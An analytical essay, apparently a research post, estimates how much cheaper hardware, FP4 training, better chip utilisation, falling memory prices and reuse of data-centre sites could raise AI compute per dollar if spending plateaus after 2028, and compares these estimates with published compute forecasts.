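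Not all of this is waste, since memory limits how fast a model can generate text, but developers can get more tokens from each reading of the parameters. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. This made the finished Beam model generate text 1.9 to 3 times as fast without changing the distribution of its answers. If generation had run twice as fast throughout reinforcement learning, Reflection could have kept the same number of training chips supplied with text using half as many generation chips. It would have needed 6,208 chips in total instead of 10,496, a 1.7-fold gain for reinforcement learning.

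### How much of the loss could developers recover?

The table converts several improvements into years of ordinary progress, at growth of 1.4 and 1.3 times a year.

| Improvement | Gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| MFU from 30% to 45% | 1.5× | 1.2–1.5 |
| MFU from 30% to 75% | 2.5× | 2.7–3.5 |
| MFU from 40% to 45% | 1.13× | 0.4 |
| Chips in use from 80% to 90%, goodput from 90% to 95%, MFU from 35% to 45% | 1.53× | 1.3–1.6 |
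| xAI from 11% to 40% | 3.6× | 3.8–4.9 |

Current Blackwell chips have a physical limit of about 75 per cent of peak, even in tests of pure multiplication. No training job will reach that limit, because every job also has to move data between chips and through memory.

A level of 45 per cent is more realistic, at least for dense models in BF16. Patel and Nishball tracked the training speed of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 128 H100s during 2024. Better software alone raised MFU from 34 to 54 per cent in BF16, a factor of nearly 1.6, and from 29.5 to 39.5 per cent in FP8. H100s had already been in widespread use for a year when that period began, yet much of their performance was still unused.

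The same history explains why utilisation falls when a new chip arrives. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that no developer had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the connections inside the racks were unreliable. New chips also tend to improve more in arithmetic speed than in other respects. In MLPerf, Nvidia's Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 twice as fast as the GB300, but its peak FP4 speed is 2.3 times as high, so the share of peak in use fell by about a seventh. For two smaller language models, the share fell by almost a third.

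The long-run trend in compute per dollar measures peak speed, so it misses these declines. If MFU fell by a seventh with each new generation, and generations came two years apart, useful compute per dollar would grow only 1.3 times a year while peak compute per dollar grew 1.4 times. Software would have to improve steadily just to keep MFU from falling. Only a lasting rise in MFU above today's level counts as a one-time gain.

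Larger clusters also lower utilisation, but by less. When Patel and Nishball increased the number of H100s training Llama 3 70B from 64 to 2,048, MFU fell from 38.1 to 35.5 per cent in FP8 and by less than one percentage point in BF16. Meta's MFU of 41 per cent on 16,000 chips is well below the later 54 per cent on 2,304, though better software explains some of the difference. A spending plateau would slow the growth of clusters and so limit further losses of this kind.

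Developers may use up much of the gain before then. Most of the work is patient software tuning, and AI can now do part of it. ByteDance's engineers continued this tuning while their models were training. Tao and colleagues used AI tools to help write their low-level chip code, and *InfraRSI* (2026) evaluates a system that tunes training software automatically, scoring it on speed and MFU. A developer that already reaches 40 per cent utilisation in its main training runs would gain only four or five months of ordinary progress by reaching 45 per cent. It probably has more to gain in reinforcement learning and in smaller experiments that nobody has tuned.

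## What would a spending plateau itself do to hardware costs?

Memory costs several times what it did at the start of 2026 because AI companies want more than manufacturers can produce. If AI spending stopped growing, prices inflated by scarcity would probably fall, and companies would have reasons to keep chips longer and reuse their buildings. Together these savings could be worth one to two years of ordinary progress, although part of that would only undo recent price rises. But flat sales could slow the research that improves each generation of chips, and over a decade that loss could exceed all the savings.

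### Rising component costs

Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52 per cent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

Ordinary memory (DRAM) became much more expensive in 2026. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) puts the rise in contract prices at about 80 per cent in the second quarter, 40 per cent in the third and 20 per cent in the fourth. The research firm TrendForce expects 10 to 15 per cent for the fourth quarter and smaller rises in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The table uses the lower fourth-quarter forecast.

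| Quarter | Rise in DRAM price | Price, with early 2026 as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2026 | 80% | 180 |
| Third, 2026 | 40% | 252 |
| Fourth, 2026 | 10–15% | 277–290 |
| First, 2027 | 5–10% | 291–319 |
| Second, 2027 | 3–8% | 300–344 |
| Third, 2027 | 0–5% | 300–362 |
| Fourth, 2027 | 0–5% | 300–380 |

HBM prices are following, because memory makers produce HBM on the same limited production lines as ordinary DRAM. TrendForce forecasts that the average HBM price will rise 121 per cent in 2027 (박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). Part of that rise comes from a shift to HBM4, a newer and more expensive type. The investment bank Cantor heard at an industry conference that SK hynix, a leading HBM maker, had set HBM4 prices at $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD (박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). The memory in Nvidia's B200 cost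 $14 to $17 per gigabyte.

Because memory is scarce, chip designers are considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve. An eight-layer stack costs 10 to 20 per cent more per gigabyte, because the chip at its base costs the same but serves less memory. The whole stack is still 20 to 27 per cent cheaper, and the same number of memory chips makes one and a half times as many stacks. But the processor gets a third less memory, which can lower its utilisation in training.

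TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will make up 47 per cent of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while the total grows by 50 per cent. On those figures, spending on everything except memory would fall by 9 per cent in 2027. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects to grow by roughly 75 per cent in its next fiscal year, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. Most of what customers pay Nvidia is margin, so the 68 per cent estimate is probably too high.

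Whole data centres cost more too. In *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, Mujtaba reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, put the cost of a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion. Such a site holds about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. With 72 chips in a rack, the whole site costs up to $184,000 per chip, including the building and power supply. Bernstein's figure for the GB200 was $82,000 per chip. Using SemiAnalysis's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt with Bernstein's chip count raises that to about $117,000.

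A Rubin chip therefore costs 1.6 to 2.2 times as much to install as a GB200. Its peak speed is 3.5 times as high in FP8 but only 1.6 times as high in BF16, so a developer still training in 16 bits would get no more compute per dollar and possibly less. In the MLPerf tests, Rubin trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the GB300, which suggests that the first buyers are getting little more training for their money, though better software should improve this.

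### Who would collect the margin that Nvidia gives up?

Scarce memory can also stop a cut in Nvidia's margin from reaching buyers. Suppose a B200 sells for $35,000 and costs $6,400 to make, including $2,900 for memory. If competition forced Nvidia's margin down to 50 per cent and production costs stayed the same, the price would fall to $12,800. Buyers would then want many more chips, but chipmakers could not build them without more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chipmakers would bid up the price of HBM until it was high enough to discourage the extra demand.

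In the extreme case, Nvidia's margin would shrink to 50% as expected, but buyers would still pay $35,000, so compute would be no cheaper. The other $17,500 would go on production. If the components other than memory still cost $3,500, the memory maker could charge $14,000, nearly five times as much as before.

Suppliers can capture part of the margin only if their components limit how many chips the industry can make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced logic production. The three memory makers could therefore do this, and so could TSMC, which controls nearly all of the packaging (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*). Custom chips need the same inputs, so switching to them does not avoid the problem.

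Memory makers already have higher operating margins than Nvidia. SK hynix (2026) reported a third-quarter operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80 per cent. Nvidia's margin in its latest quarter was 67 per cent.

### What happens to prices in a glut

Scarcity prices last only while demand keeps ahead of supply. When total spending is fixed, the average price is simply

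price per unit = spending ÷ units supplied

so suppliers that have planned for growth push prices down when the growth fails to come. SK hynix told investors that it expects the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow 40 per cent a year until 2030, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. If spending instead stayed flat for two years, the market would be about half the size that the company had planned for. Factories take years to build, so much of the new capacity would arrive anyway. If suppliers delivered 25 per cent more memory in each of those years for the same total revenue, the price would fall by 36 per cent. Some of that fall would be ordinary progress in making memory, which the long-run trend already includes.

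The memory slump of 2022–23 was steeper. The contract price of a standard DRAM chip fell 62 per cent, from $3.41 in early 2022 to $1.30 in September 2023. SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023 on revenue of 32.8 trillion. Memory factories are expensive to build but cheap to keep running, so makers kept selling below the cost of production for a time before they cut output.

Graphics cards offer a weaker precedent. Demand from gamers and cryptocurrency miners collapsed in 2022, and in the quarter to July Nvidia's revenue fell 19 per cent from the quarter before. Its gross margin dropped from 65.5 to 43.5 per cent, mostly because it wrote down the value of unsold stock. The margin was back at 63 per cent two quarters later. A brief glut may therefore give buyers some cheap chips without changing what Nvidia can charge for the next generation.

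Neither episode matches a spending plateau closely. In 2022 people bought fewer phones, computers and graphics cards, whereas in a plateau AI companies would keep spending as much as before. Contracts are also different now. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers, usually for five years. These cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, set a price range and require deposits. The company says it has effectively sold out until 2029, counting orders still under discussion, and it expects the shortage to last until 2030. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, suggests that the industry is moving from booms and busts to more predictable business, at least for now.

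The contracts would slow a fall in prices but not prevent it. Suppose the market price dropped by 60 per cent, half the supply was under contract, and the contracts allowed a cut of only 20 per cent. The average price would still fall by 40 per cent. Nvidia's customers might wait longer for lower prices, since Kerravala reports that the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

The savings from cheaper memory would depend on memory's share of a data centre's cost. The B200s in Bernstein's $35 billion site contain memory that cost about $1.2 billion at 2025 prices and would cost $2.6 billion at $32 per gigabyte. If Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, memory would make up 7 per cent of the site's new total cost. If Nvidia kept a 75 per cent margin, each extra dollar of memory cost would add four dollars to the price, and memory with its markup would make up 26 per cent of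 the total.

| What counts as memory | Share of spending | Gain if prices halve | Gain if prices fall by two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM at cost | 7% | 1.04× | 1.05× |
| HBM with Nvidia's margin | 26% | 1.15× | 1.21× |
| All memory in cloud companies' 2026 spending | 47% | 1.31× | 1.46× |

The last row includes memory for ordinary servers and storage, so it overstates the gain for a training system. A gain of 1.15 times equals about half a year of ordinary progress and would mostly restore what buyers lost in 2026 and 2027. Compute per dollar would grow faster than usual during the first years of the plateau, but only because it had grown more slowly beforehand. A forecast that extends the old trend from 2025 should therefore not also add the recovery.

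### Keeping chips longer

A company can also save money by replacing its hardware less often. Epoch AI modelled a one-gigawatt data centre full of GB200 systems, owned by a large American cloud company. It costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Epoch converted purchase costs to yearly costs using a capital recovery factor, the fraction of an investment that must be paid each year to repay it with interest over its life. The factor was 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year. Electricity is a much smaller cost, about $0.6 billion a year at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and Epoch's assumed rate of use, so chips a company has already paid for are cheap to keep running.

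Cutting the yearly cost from $8.5 billion to $7 billion sounds like a 1.21-fold gain in compute per dollar. But it compares the cost of the same GB200s, and by the seventh year a new chip would offer about ten times as much compute for the money if the trend held at 1.4 times a year. A better test is how much working compute a company has if it spends the same amount every year and keeps each batch of chips for n years. If compute per dollar grows by a factor of r a year,

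total compute = latest year's purchase × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/rⁿ⁻¹)

The table compares the result with a five-year life.

| Years in service | r = 1.4 | r = 1.3 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78× | 0.75× | 0.66× |
| 5 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 7 | 1.11× | 1.15× | 1.28× |

Keeping chips for two more years adds 11 to 15 per cent to total compute at the usual rate of progress, because the oldest batches contribute so little. The gain rises to 28 per cent if progress slows to a factor of 1.1 a year, so keeping chips longer partly makes up for the slowdown. Old chips are poorly suited to frontier training runs, but they can run models for users or small experiments, which frees newer chips for training.

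Older chips also use power and space. If each year's purchase draws the same amount of electricity, a company that keeps chips for seven years instead of five needs 40 per cent more power capacity.

### Reusing buildings and power connections

In the comments under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov described a leading developer that spends $200 billion every two years to build five gigawatts of new data centres. Of that, $140 billion goes to computing hardware and $60 billion to buildings, power and cooling that could outlast several generations of chips. If the developer put its next generation of chips in the old sites, the same budget could buy up to 1.43 times as much hardware.

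The gain would take a few years to arrive. Refilling five gigawatts costs $140 billion, which leaves $60 billion for new sites. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that adds 1.5 gigawatts, bringing the total to 6.5, or 1.3 times as much. After the next round the developer would have nearly seven gigawatts, and reuse alone could never take it much past that. Nesov thought such a developer might slowly reach ten gigawatts in the 2030s, but refilling ten at the same $28 billion per gigawatt would cost $280 billion, so it would also need a larger budget or cheaper equipment.

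Old sites can take new chips only if the new racks need similar power and cooling, and so far each generation has needed more. Dividing a gigawatt by the number of racks gives about 170 kilowatts per rack in Bernstein's GB200 site and 280 in Foxconn's Vera Rubin site, including cooling and other shared loads. Nesov put a rack of Rubin Ultra, the next version, at 600 kilowatts. A site with enough total power might still need new cables, pipes and cooling equipment for racks that use that much power.

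Reusing sites also conflicts with keeping chips longer. A developer can't put new chips into a full building until it removes the old ones, and running the old ones elsewhere requires another building. The 1.3-fold gain from reusing sites and the 1.1-fold gain from keeping chips longer therefore don't multiply, except where a company has spare space and power.

### Longer training runs

Nesov also expects training runs to last longer than the usual three and a half months once the largest systems grow more slowly and training methods stabilize. A seven-month run on the same chips uses twice as much compute and costs twice as much, so compute per dollar stays the same. The developer has only shifted compute to one model from experiments, other models and users.

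The reason to expect longer runs is that waiting becomes less worthwhile. Suppose a developer wants the most capable model it can finish by a certain date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but ties it to older chips and methods. If the value of a month of training grows by a factor of G each year, a run of T years achieves

useful training by the deadline ∝ T × G^(−T)

which is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln(G). Suppose better methods triple the value of each operation every year. While training systems also become 3.55 times as fast each year, G is 10.7 and the best length is about five months. If the systems' growth slows to 1.4 times a year, G falls to 4.2 and the best length rises to about eight months.

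On these assumptions, the largest run's compute would grow by a factor of about 1.6 as the industry adjusted, equal to one and a half years of growth at 1.4 times a year. A fixed budget would still buy the same total compute, and developers would wait longer to learn from their mistakes because each run would take longer.

### Would flat sales slow chip research?

All of these savings assume that chips keep improving at the usual rate. A commenter on Nesov's essay questioned this, arguing that hardware efficiency probably depends on total compute spending. If so, a plateau would slow improvements in chips as well as growth in the number that companies buy.

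The size of the effect depends on how research turns into better chips. One common assumption is that every doubling of all the research spending so far brings the same percentage improvement. While research spending grows at a steady rate, so does compute per dollar. When research spending goes flat, each doubling takes longer than the last. If spending had been growing by a factor of s a year,

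rate of progress after t years = initial rate ÷ (1 + t × ln(s))

where the rates are logarithms of yearly growth. The table starts from growth of 1.4 times a year. Its 57 per cent is the latest yearly growth in Nvidia's operating expenses, while the 10 per cent is an illustrative rate for research across the whole chip industry.

| Research growth before the plateau | Yearly progress after five years | Total gain after three years | Total gain after ten years |
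|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.26× | 2.4× | 11× |
| 57% a year | 1.11× | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| No slowdown in progress | 1.40× | 2.7× | 29× |

After ten years, even the milder case leaves developers with less than half the compute per dollar they would otherwise have. None of the savings above could offset that loss. After three years, the loss is only about 11 per cent.

The severe case seems unlikely. Nvidia's spending has soared in recent years without a clear, lasting rise in the long-run rate of improvement, so a halt in that spending probably would not cut the rate so sharply. Manufacturing research also has other funding. AI chips used only about an eighth of the most advanced logic production in 2025, and makers of phones and computers helped pay for the rest. HBM and advanced packaging depend much more on AI, so progress there would be more vulnerable to a plateau.

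Nvidia could keep raising its research spending for some time even if its sales stayed flat. In the October quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses. With constant sales and its present margin, those expenses could grow 57 per cent a year for about five years before they used up the gross profit. If competition cut the margin to 50 per cent at the same volume, they would use it up after two and a half years. Shareholders might not accept rising research budgets without rising sales.

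Nesov replied to the commenter that advances in chips take many years, so the boom of 2022 to 2030 has yet to show its full effect on efficiency. If experience and research matter as much as the commenter believed, the results of the boom could keep progress going through the 2030s, and if they matter less, a plateau would do less harm. Nvidia's published plans support the idea of a delay, since they already run to the Feynman generation in 2028. Cuts made after 2028 would first affect chips sold in the early 2030s. Another commenter expected research on AI chips to produce results before 2030, in which case much of the benefit would arrive while spending was still growing.

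## What do the gains add up to, and how long would they last?

A developer that trains in 8 bits on Nvidia chips could roughly double its compute per dollar through cheaper hardware, 4-bit training and better utilisation. That equals two to three years of ordinary progress, though the estimates run from just over one year to more than four. A developer that already trains in 4 bits on its own chips has less than half a year of progress left to gain. Companies are taking some of these gains now, while their budgets are still rising, which leaves less to offset a plateau.

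### Counting each gain once

Nvidia's customers can avoid its margin by getting a price cut or by switching to custom chips. Both save much the same money, so the estimate counts that saving once. The estimate also leaves out gains a developer already has. For example, the leading developers have probably moved to 8-bit training, so the only number-format gain left to them is the step from 8 bits to 4. The gains that remain are multiplied together, because lower chip prices, faster formats and higher utilization each raise compute per dollar by a separate factor.

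Multiplying the gains from FP4 and better utilisation gives only an approximate combined gain. The matrix multiplications that FP4 can speed up take about 57 per cent of an 8-bit training step on a GB200. Suppose FP4 alone would make training 1.4 times as fast and better software alone would make it 1.3 times as fast. The product is 1.82. If the software shortens only communication and other delays, the matrix multiplications take up more of the remaining step, so FP4 helps more and the combined gain is 2.07. If the software shortens only the matrix multiplications, FP4 has less left to speed up and the combined gain is 1.67. Engineers usually improve both, so the product is a reasonable estimate.

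### Three estimates

The table applies these rules to a developer that buys Nvidia chips and trains in FP8.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| FP4 instead of FP8 | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Better utilisation | 1.13× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Combined gain | 1.49× | 2.03× | 3.36× |
| Years of progress at 1.4× a year | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress at 1.3× a year | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
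| Yearly growth if spread over three years, from 1.4× | 1.60× | 1.77× | 2.10× |

The low figure for hardware is the gain if Nvidia's margin were 50 per cent, using Bernstein's cost shares. The middle figure is close to the gain from the same margin using SemiAnalysis's figures, and to the gain from renting Google's Ironwood chips. To reach 1.6, a developer would need its own chip programme as good as Google's.

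The low and middle figures for FP4 include the extra training that a 4-bit model needs to match an 8-bit one. The high figure applies if the developer accepts a slightly worse model and gets the full speedup Nvidia measured on the GB200. The low, middle and high figures for utilisation are the gains from raising it to 45 per cent of peak from 40, 35 and 30 per cent respectively.

The three gains are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges. If their uncertainties are independent, we can combine them by measuring the distance from the middle to the end of each range on a logarithmic scale, adding the squares and taking the square root. This gives a narrower range of 1.7 to 2.7 times, or 1.6 to 3.0 years of growth at 1.4 times a year. The uncertainties may not be fully independent, though, since a developer with excellent engineers, for instance, would probably do well on all three.

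The gains look much smaller beside recent growth in frontier training compute, which Epoch AI puts at 5 times a year. At that rate, the middle case equals five months of growth and the high case nine. That growth may slow even if budgets keep rising. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of it since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that runs could stop getting longer after 2027. Without that third, compute would grow about 2.9 times a year, and the middle case would equal eight months of growth.

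One-time gains could also keep compute growing at its earlier rate for a short time after budgets stop rising. That rate is 3.55 times a year in Nesov's table, so the gap between it and ordinary progress widens by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The middle case would cover that gap for nine months and the high case for 16 months, but only if the whole gain could be achieved that quickly.

If the middle gain arrives over three years instead, compute per dollar grows 5.6-fold in that time, compared with 2.7-fold on the ordinary trend. In the fourth year, growth returns to the ordinary rate of 1.4-fold a year.

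### Who has the most left to gain

The answer changes considerably with a developer's starting point.

| Starting point | Hardware | Format | Utilisation | Combined | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips, FP8, 30% utilisation | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2.34× | 2.5–3.2 |
| Two thirds custom chips, FP8, 35% utilisation | 1.08× | 1.2× | 1.29× | 1.67× | 1.5–2.0 |
| Own chips, FP4, 40% utilisation | 1× | 1× | 1.13× | 1.13× | 0.4–0.5 |

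The middle row resembles Anthropic's mix of hardware, although Anthropic does not publish its number formats or utilisation. The last row shows where Google would be if it trained in FP4 on its latest TPUs. It excludes any gain from lower margins at Google's design partners, which could add a few per cent.

A badly run fleet can gain far more. If xAI raised its utilisation from the reported 11 per cent to 40 per cent, and also got the middle gains from hardware and FP4, its compute per dollar would rise 5.7-fold. But most of that increase would only bring xAI level with its rivals. The industry's largest training runs would grow by much less, because the companies with the most efficient systems have already made most of these gains.

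A developer still training in BF16 would also gain a factor of 1.6 by switching to FP8, which would raise the middle estimate from 2.03 to about 3.2.

### Taking the gains before the plateau

Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that cheaper chips would add compute to the systems built before the slowdown, which would make the later drop in growth sharper. A $140 billion system would hold more chips, but a $770 billion system would still be unaffordable in 2030.

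The table shows the effect of the middle gain. Compute starts at 1, three years before the plateau. It is assumed to grow by a factor of 3.55 a year until the plateau and 1.4 a year afterwards, apart from the gain.

| When the gain arrives | Compute when the plateau begins | Compute three years later | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45 | 123 | 3.55× | 1.40× |
| In the three years before | 91 | 249 | 4.49× | 1.40× |
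| In the three years after | 45 | 249 | 3.55× | 1.77× |

Three years into the plateau, the developer has the same compute whether the gain came early or late. An early gain provides more compute in total because the developer has the extra compute for longer, but it doesn't soften the drop in growth.

Timing matters even more for Nesov's question of how long it would take to repeat the scaling of 2022 to 2028. Without the middle gain, a second 2,000-fold increase takes 22.6 years. If the gain arrives after 2028, that falls to 20.5 years. If it arrives before 2028, the original increase becomes about 4,000-fold, and repeating it takes 24.7 years.

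Recent evidence suggests that the gains from custom chips, at least, will arrive early. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Meanwhile, budgets are still rising steeply. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gains from FP4 may also arrive early, since the hardware is already in place and the shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to use it.

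### Gains that only a plateau would release

The counterargument is that a plateau would itself cause some of the savings, starting with the collapse in Nvidia's margin that romeo predicted. Nvidia can charge four times its production cost partly because customers compete for too few chips. If their budgets stopped growing while chip factories kept expanding, Nvidia would have to compete harder on price. Its margin was still about 75 per cent in late 2026, but spending was still rising rapidly then, so this argument gives no reason to expect a fall by that point.

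But the margin may shrink earlier, because custom chips already give the largest buyers an alternative. The saving would then be split between the boom and the plateau.

Utilisation might also improve once growth stops. The commenter who expected Nvidia's margin to mostly disappear by 2030 guessed that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies paused all growth in compute and hiring, partly because they would have time to make better use of the people and machines they already had. This guess is about research output rather than chip utilisation, but it fits the H100's large software gains in 2024.

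Reusing buildings is the clearest example of a gain that depends on a spending plateau, because a rapidly expanding company has to fill its old sites and also build new ones. The saving can be combined with a lower Nvidia margin. One example, using SemiAnalysis's costs, is a developer with a full one-gigawatt site and $50 billion to spend on its next generation of equipment.

| | Cost to refill the site | Cost of each new gigawatt | Capacity afterwards |
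|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's margin stays at 75% | $34 billion | $50 billion | 1.32 GW |
| Nvidia's margin falls to 50% | $23 billion | $39 billion | 1.69 GW |

Without reuse, the same $50 billion would buy 1 gigawatt at the old margin and 1.28 at the new one. Reuse multiplies both figures by 1.32, so in this first round the two gains are independent. The calculation assumes the new racks fit the old site's power and cooling, which has not been true of recent generations.

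Multiplying the middle estimate by 1.3 for reused buildings gives a 2.6-fold gain, equivalent to 2.9 to 3.7 years of progress. This excludes any fall in memory prices, which would mostly reverse the price increases of 2026 and 2027.

Developers will probably use much of the 2.03x gain before a plateau begins. If they use half of it by then, measured on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.42 remains. Reusing buildings raises that to 1.85, or roughly two years of progress. Half is only an illustration, but it shows how a developer could use most of its FP4 and custom-chip gains before a plateau and still have some gains left.

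Slower chip research could eventually cancel the one-time gains. If each doubling of cumulative research brings the same improvement, and research spending had been growing by 10 per cent a year before it went flat, this would take about six years for the low gain, eight for the middle gain and 11 for the high gain. After that, developers would have less compute per dollar than if the old trend had continued without the one-time gains.

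### Two routes to 1.55 times a year

The comments under *Slowdown After 2028* also contain a check on the long-run growth rate. romeo started from the supply of chips instead of from money:

training compute = performance per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share used in the run × length of the run

For the three years after the essay, romeo estimated that performance per unit of area would grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, production of AI chips by 1.65 and the share used in the largest run by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 3.3 a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses a similar breakdown, with global compute growing by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share by 1.5.

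Two of the terms include one-time gains. AI chips used only 5 to 10 per cent of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so production could grow quickly by taking over capacity from other products. Once that capacity is used up, output depends on building new factories. The share used in one run also can't grow forever. romeo therefore projected that growth would slow to about 1.3 times a year for production and 1.2 times for chip efficiency, and that the share would stop growing.

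| | romeo | Nesov |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Chip supply | Spending |
| First factor | Production, 1.3× | Investment, 1.1× |
| Second factor | Performance per unit of area, 1.2× | Compute per dollar, 1.4× |
| Product | 1.56× | 1.54× |

Nesov's investment figure assumes that the largest AI companies of 2050 each year spend three times the cost of the largest 2027–2029 projects, and that one training system uses two years of that spending. Such a system would be worth $840 billion, six times the $140 billion of 2028. Tripling yearly spending over 22 years requires growth of only about 5% a year. The remaining doubling comes from putting two years of spending into one system, which is a one-time change.

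The estimates agree less closely than their matching totals suggest. romeo thought production and efficiency might each grow only 1.2 times a year, which would move the end of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2045 to 2049. romeo later raised the efficiency estimate to 1.25 times a year, which would put the date at about 2044 if production still grew 1.3 times a year.

The supply model also shows a limit on savings from lower margins, because it does not include prices. If Nvidia halves its prices and factories produce the same number of chips, the world has no more compute. One developer can still gain by buying a larger share, but all of them can gain only if production rises. FP4 and better utilisation don't have this limit, because they get more work from each chip. On the middle estimates, the two together would get 1.56 times as much work from each chip, which would bring the date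 forward by one year at growth of 1.55 times a year. Adding the hardware saving would bring that to 1.6 years.

### How forecasts treat one-time gains

Most published forecasts of a compute slowdown don't count these gains separately. Europe 2031's 2026 *Compute Forecast* measures global AI capacity in gigawatts. It projects that capacity will grow from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with yearly growth falling from 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by then. Thinner margins, shorter formats and better utilisation don't change the power a chip draws, so a forecast in gigawatts leaves out what they add to each site.

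It also leaves out ordinary improvements in chips. Epoch AI estimates that 2.5 to 3 times as much power in 2026 would give the leading developers about four times as much compute, so each watt would deliver 1.3 to 1.6 times as much compute as a year earlier. If that rate of improvement continued, 1.25 times as much power a year later would provide 1.7 to 2 times as much compute.

The size of the gains also depends on what causes the slowdown. A spending plateau limits demand, but Europe 2031 expects limits on supply, mainly of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. When supply is short, chipmakers have little reason to lower their prices, so the hardware saving may never happen. Developers would then depend on the gains from FP4 and utilisation, which are worth 1.3 to 1.7 years of progress on the middle estimates.

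Epoch AI earlier forecast that the limiting factor would be construction times, which cheaper chips would not shorten. It expected longer lead times to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Builders have since moved faster than Epoch AI assumed. It had expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030 but now expects it in January 2028.

Other forecasts work in dollars and apply a single rate for hardware progress. Epoch AI's projection of how many large models developers will train varied investment between scenarios but not the improvement in price-performance. AI 2027's forecast for the leading company assumes that utilisation stays at 40 per cent. romeo's forecast to 2045 is unusual in naming a one-time gain, a fourfold increase from Nvidia's margin.

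A few forecasts estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes about one year of the delay in its forecast for a superhuman coder to slower growth in the leading project's compute and workforce. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. It uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, agents reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

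The model by Whitfill and colleagues can be used to estimate how much a one-time gain in compute would add to capabilities. It makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in research and training compute, and the two grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. Doubling compute should therefore roughly double the time horizon once algorithms catch up. The horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so the middle estimate would supply about seven months of progress. The *AI Futures* forecasters put the more recent doubling time at about four months, which would reduce the gain to about four months of progress. The model also assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and not on the number of researchers, human or AI. If AI could speed up research without more chips, the model would overstate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay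 progress.

Lu argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) that hardware, algorithms and systems must keep getting more efficient for scaling to continue at an acceptable cost. The middle estimate of the one-time gains is equivalent to one doubling, and the high estimate is equivalent to 1.7 doublings. Ordinary progress, at 1.4 times a year, adds another doubling about every two years.
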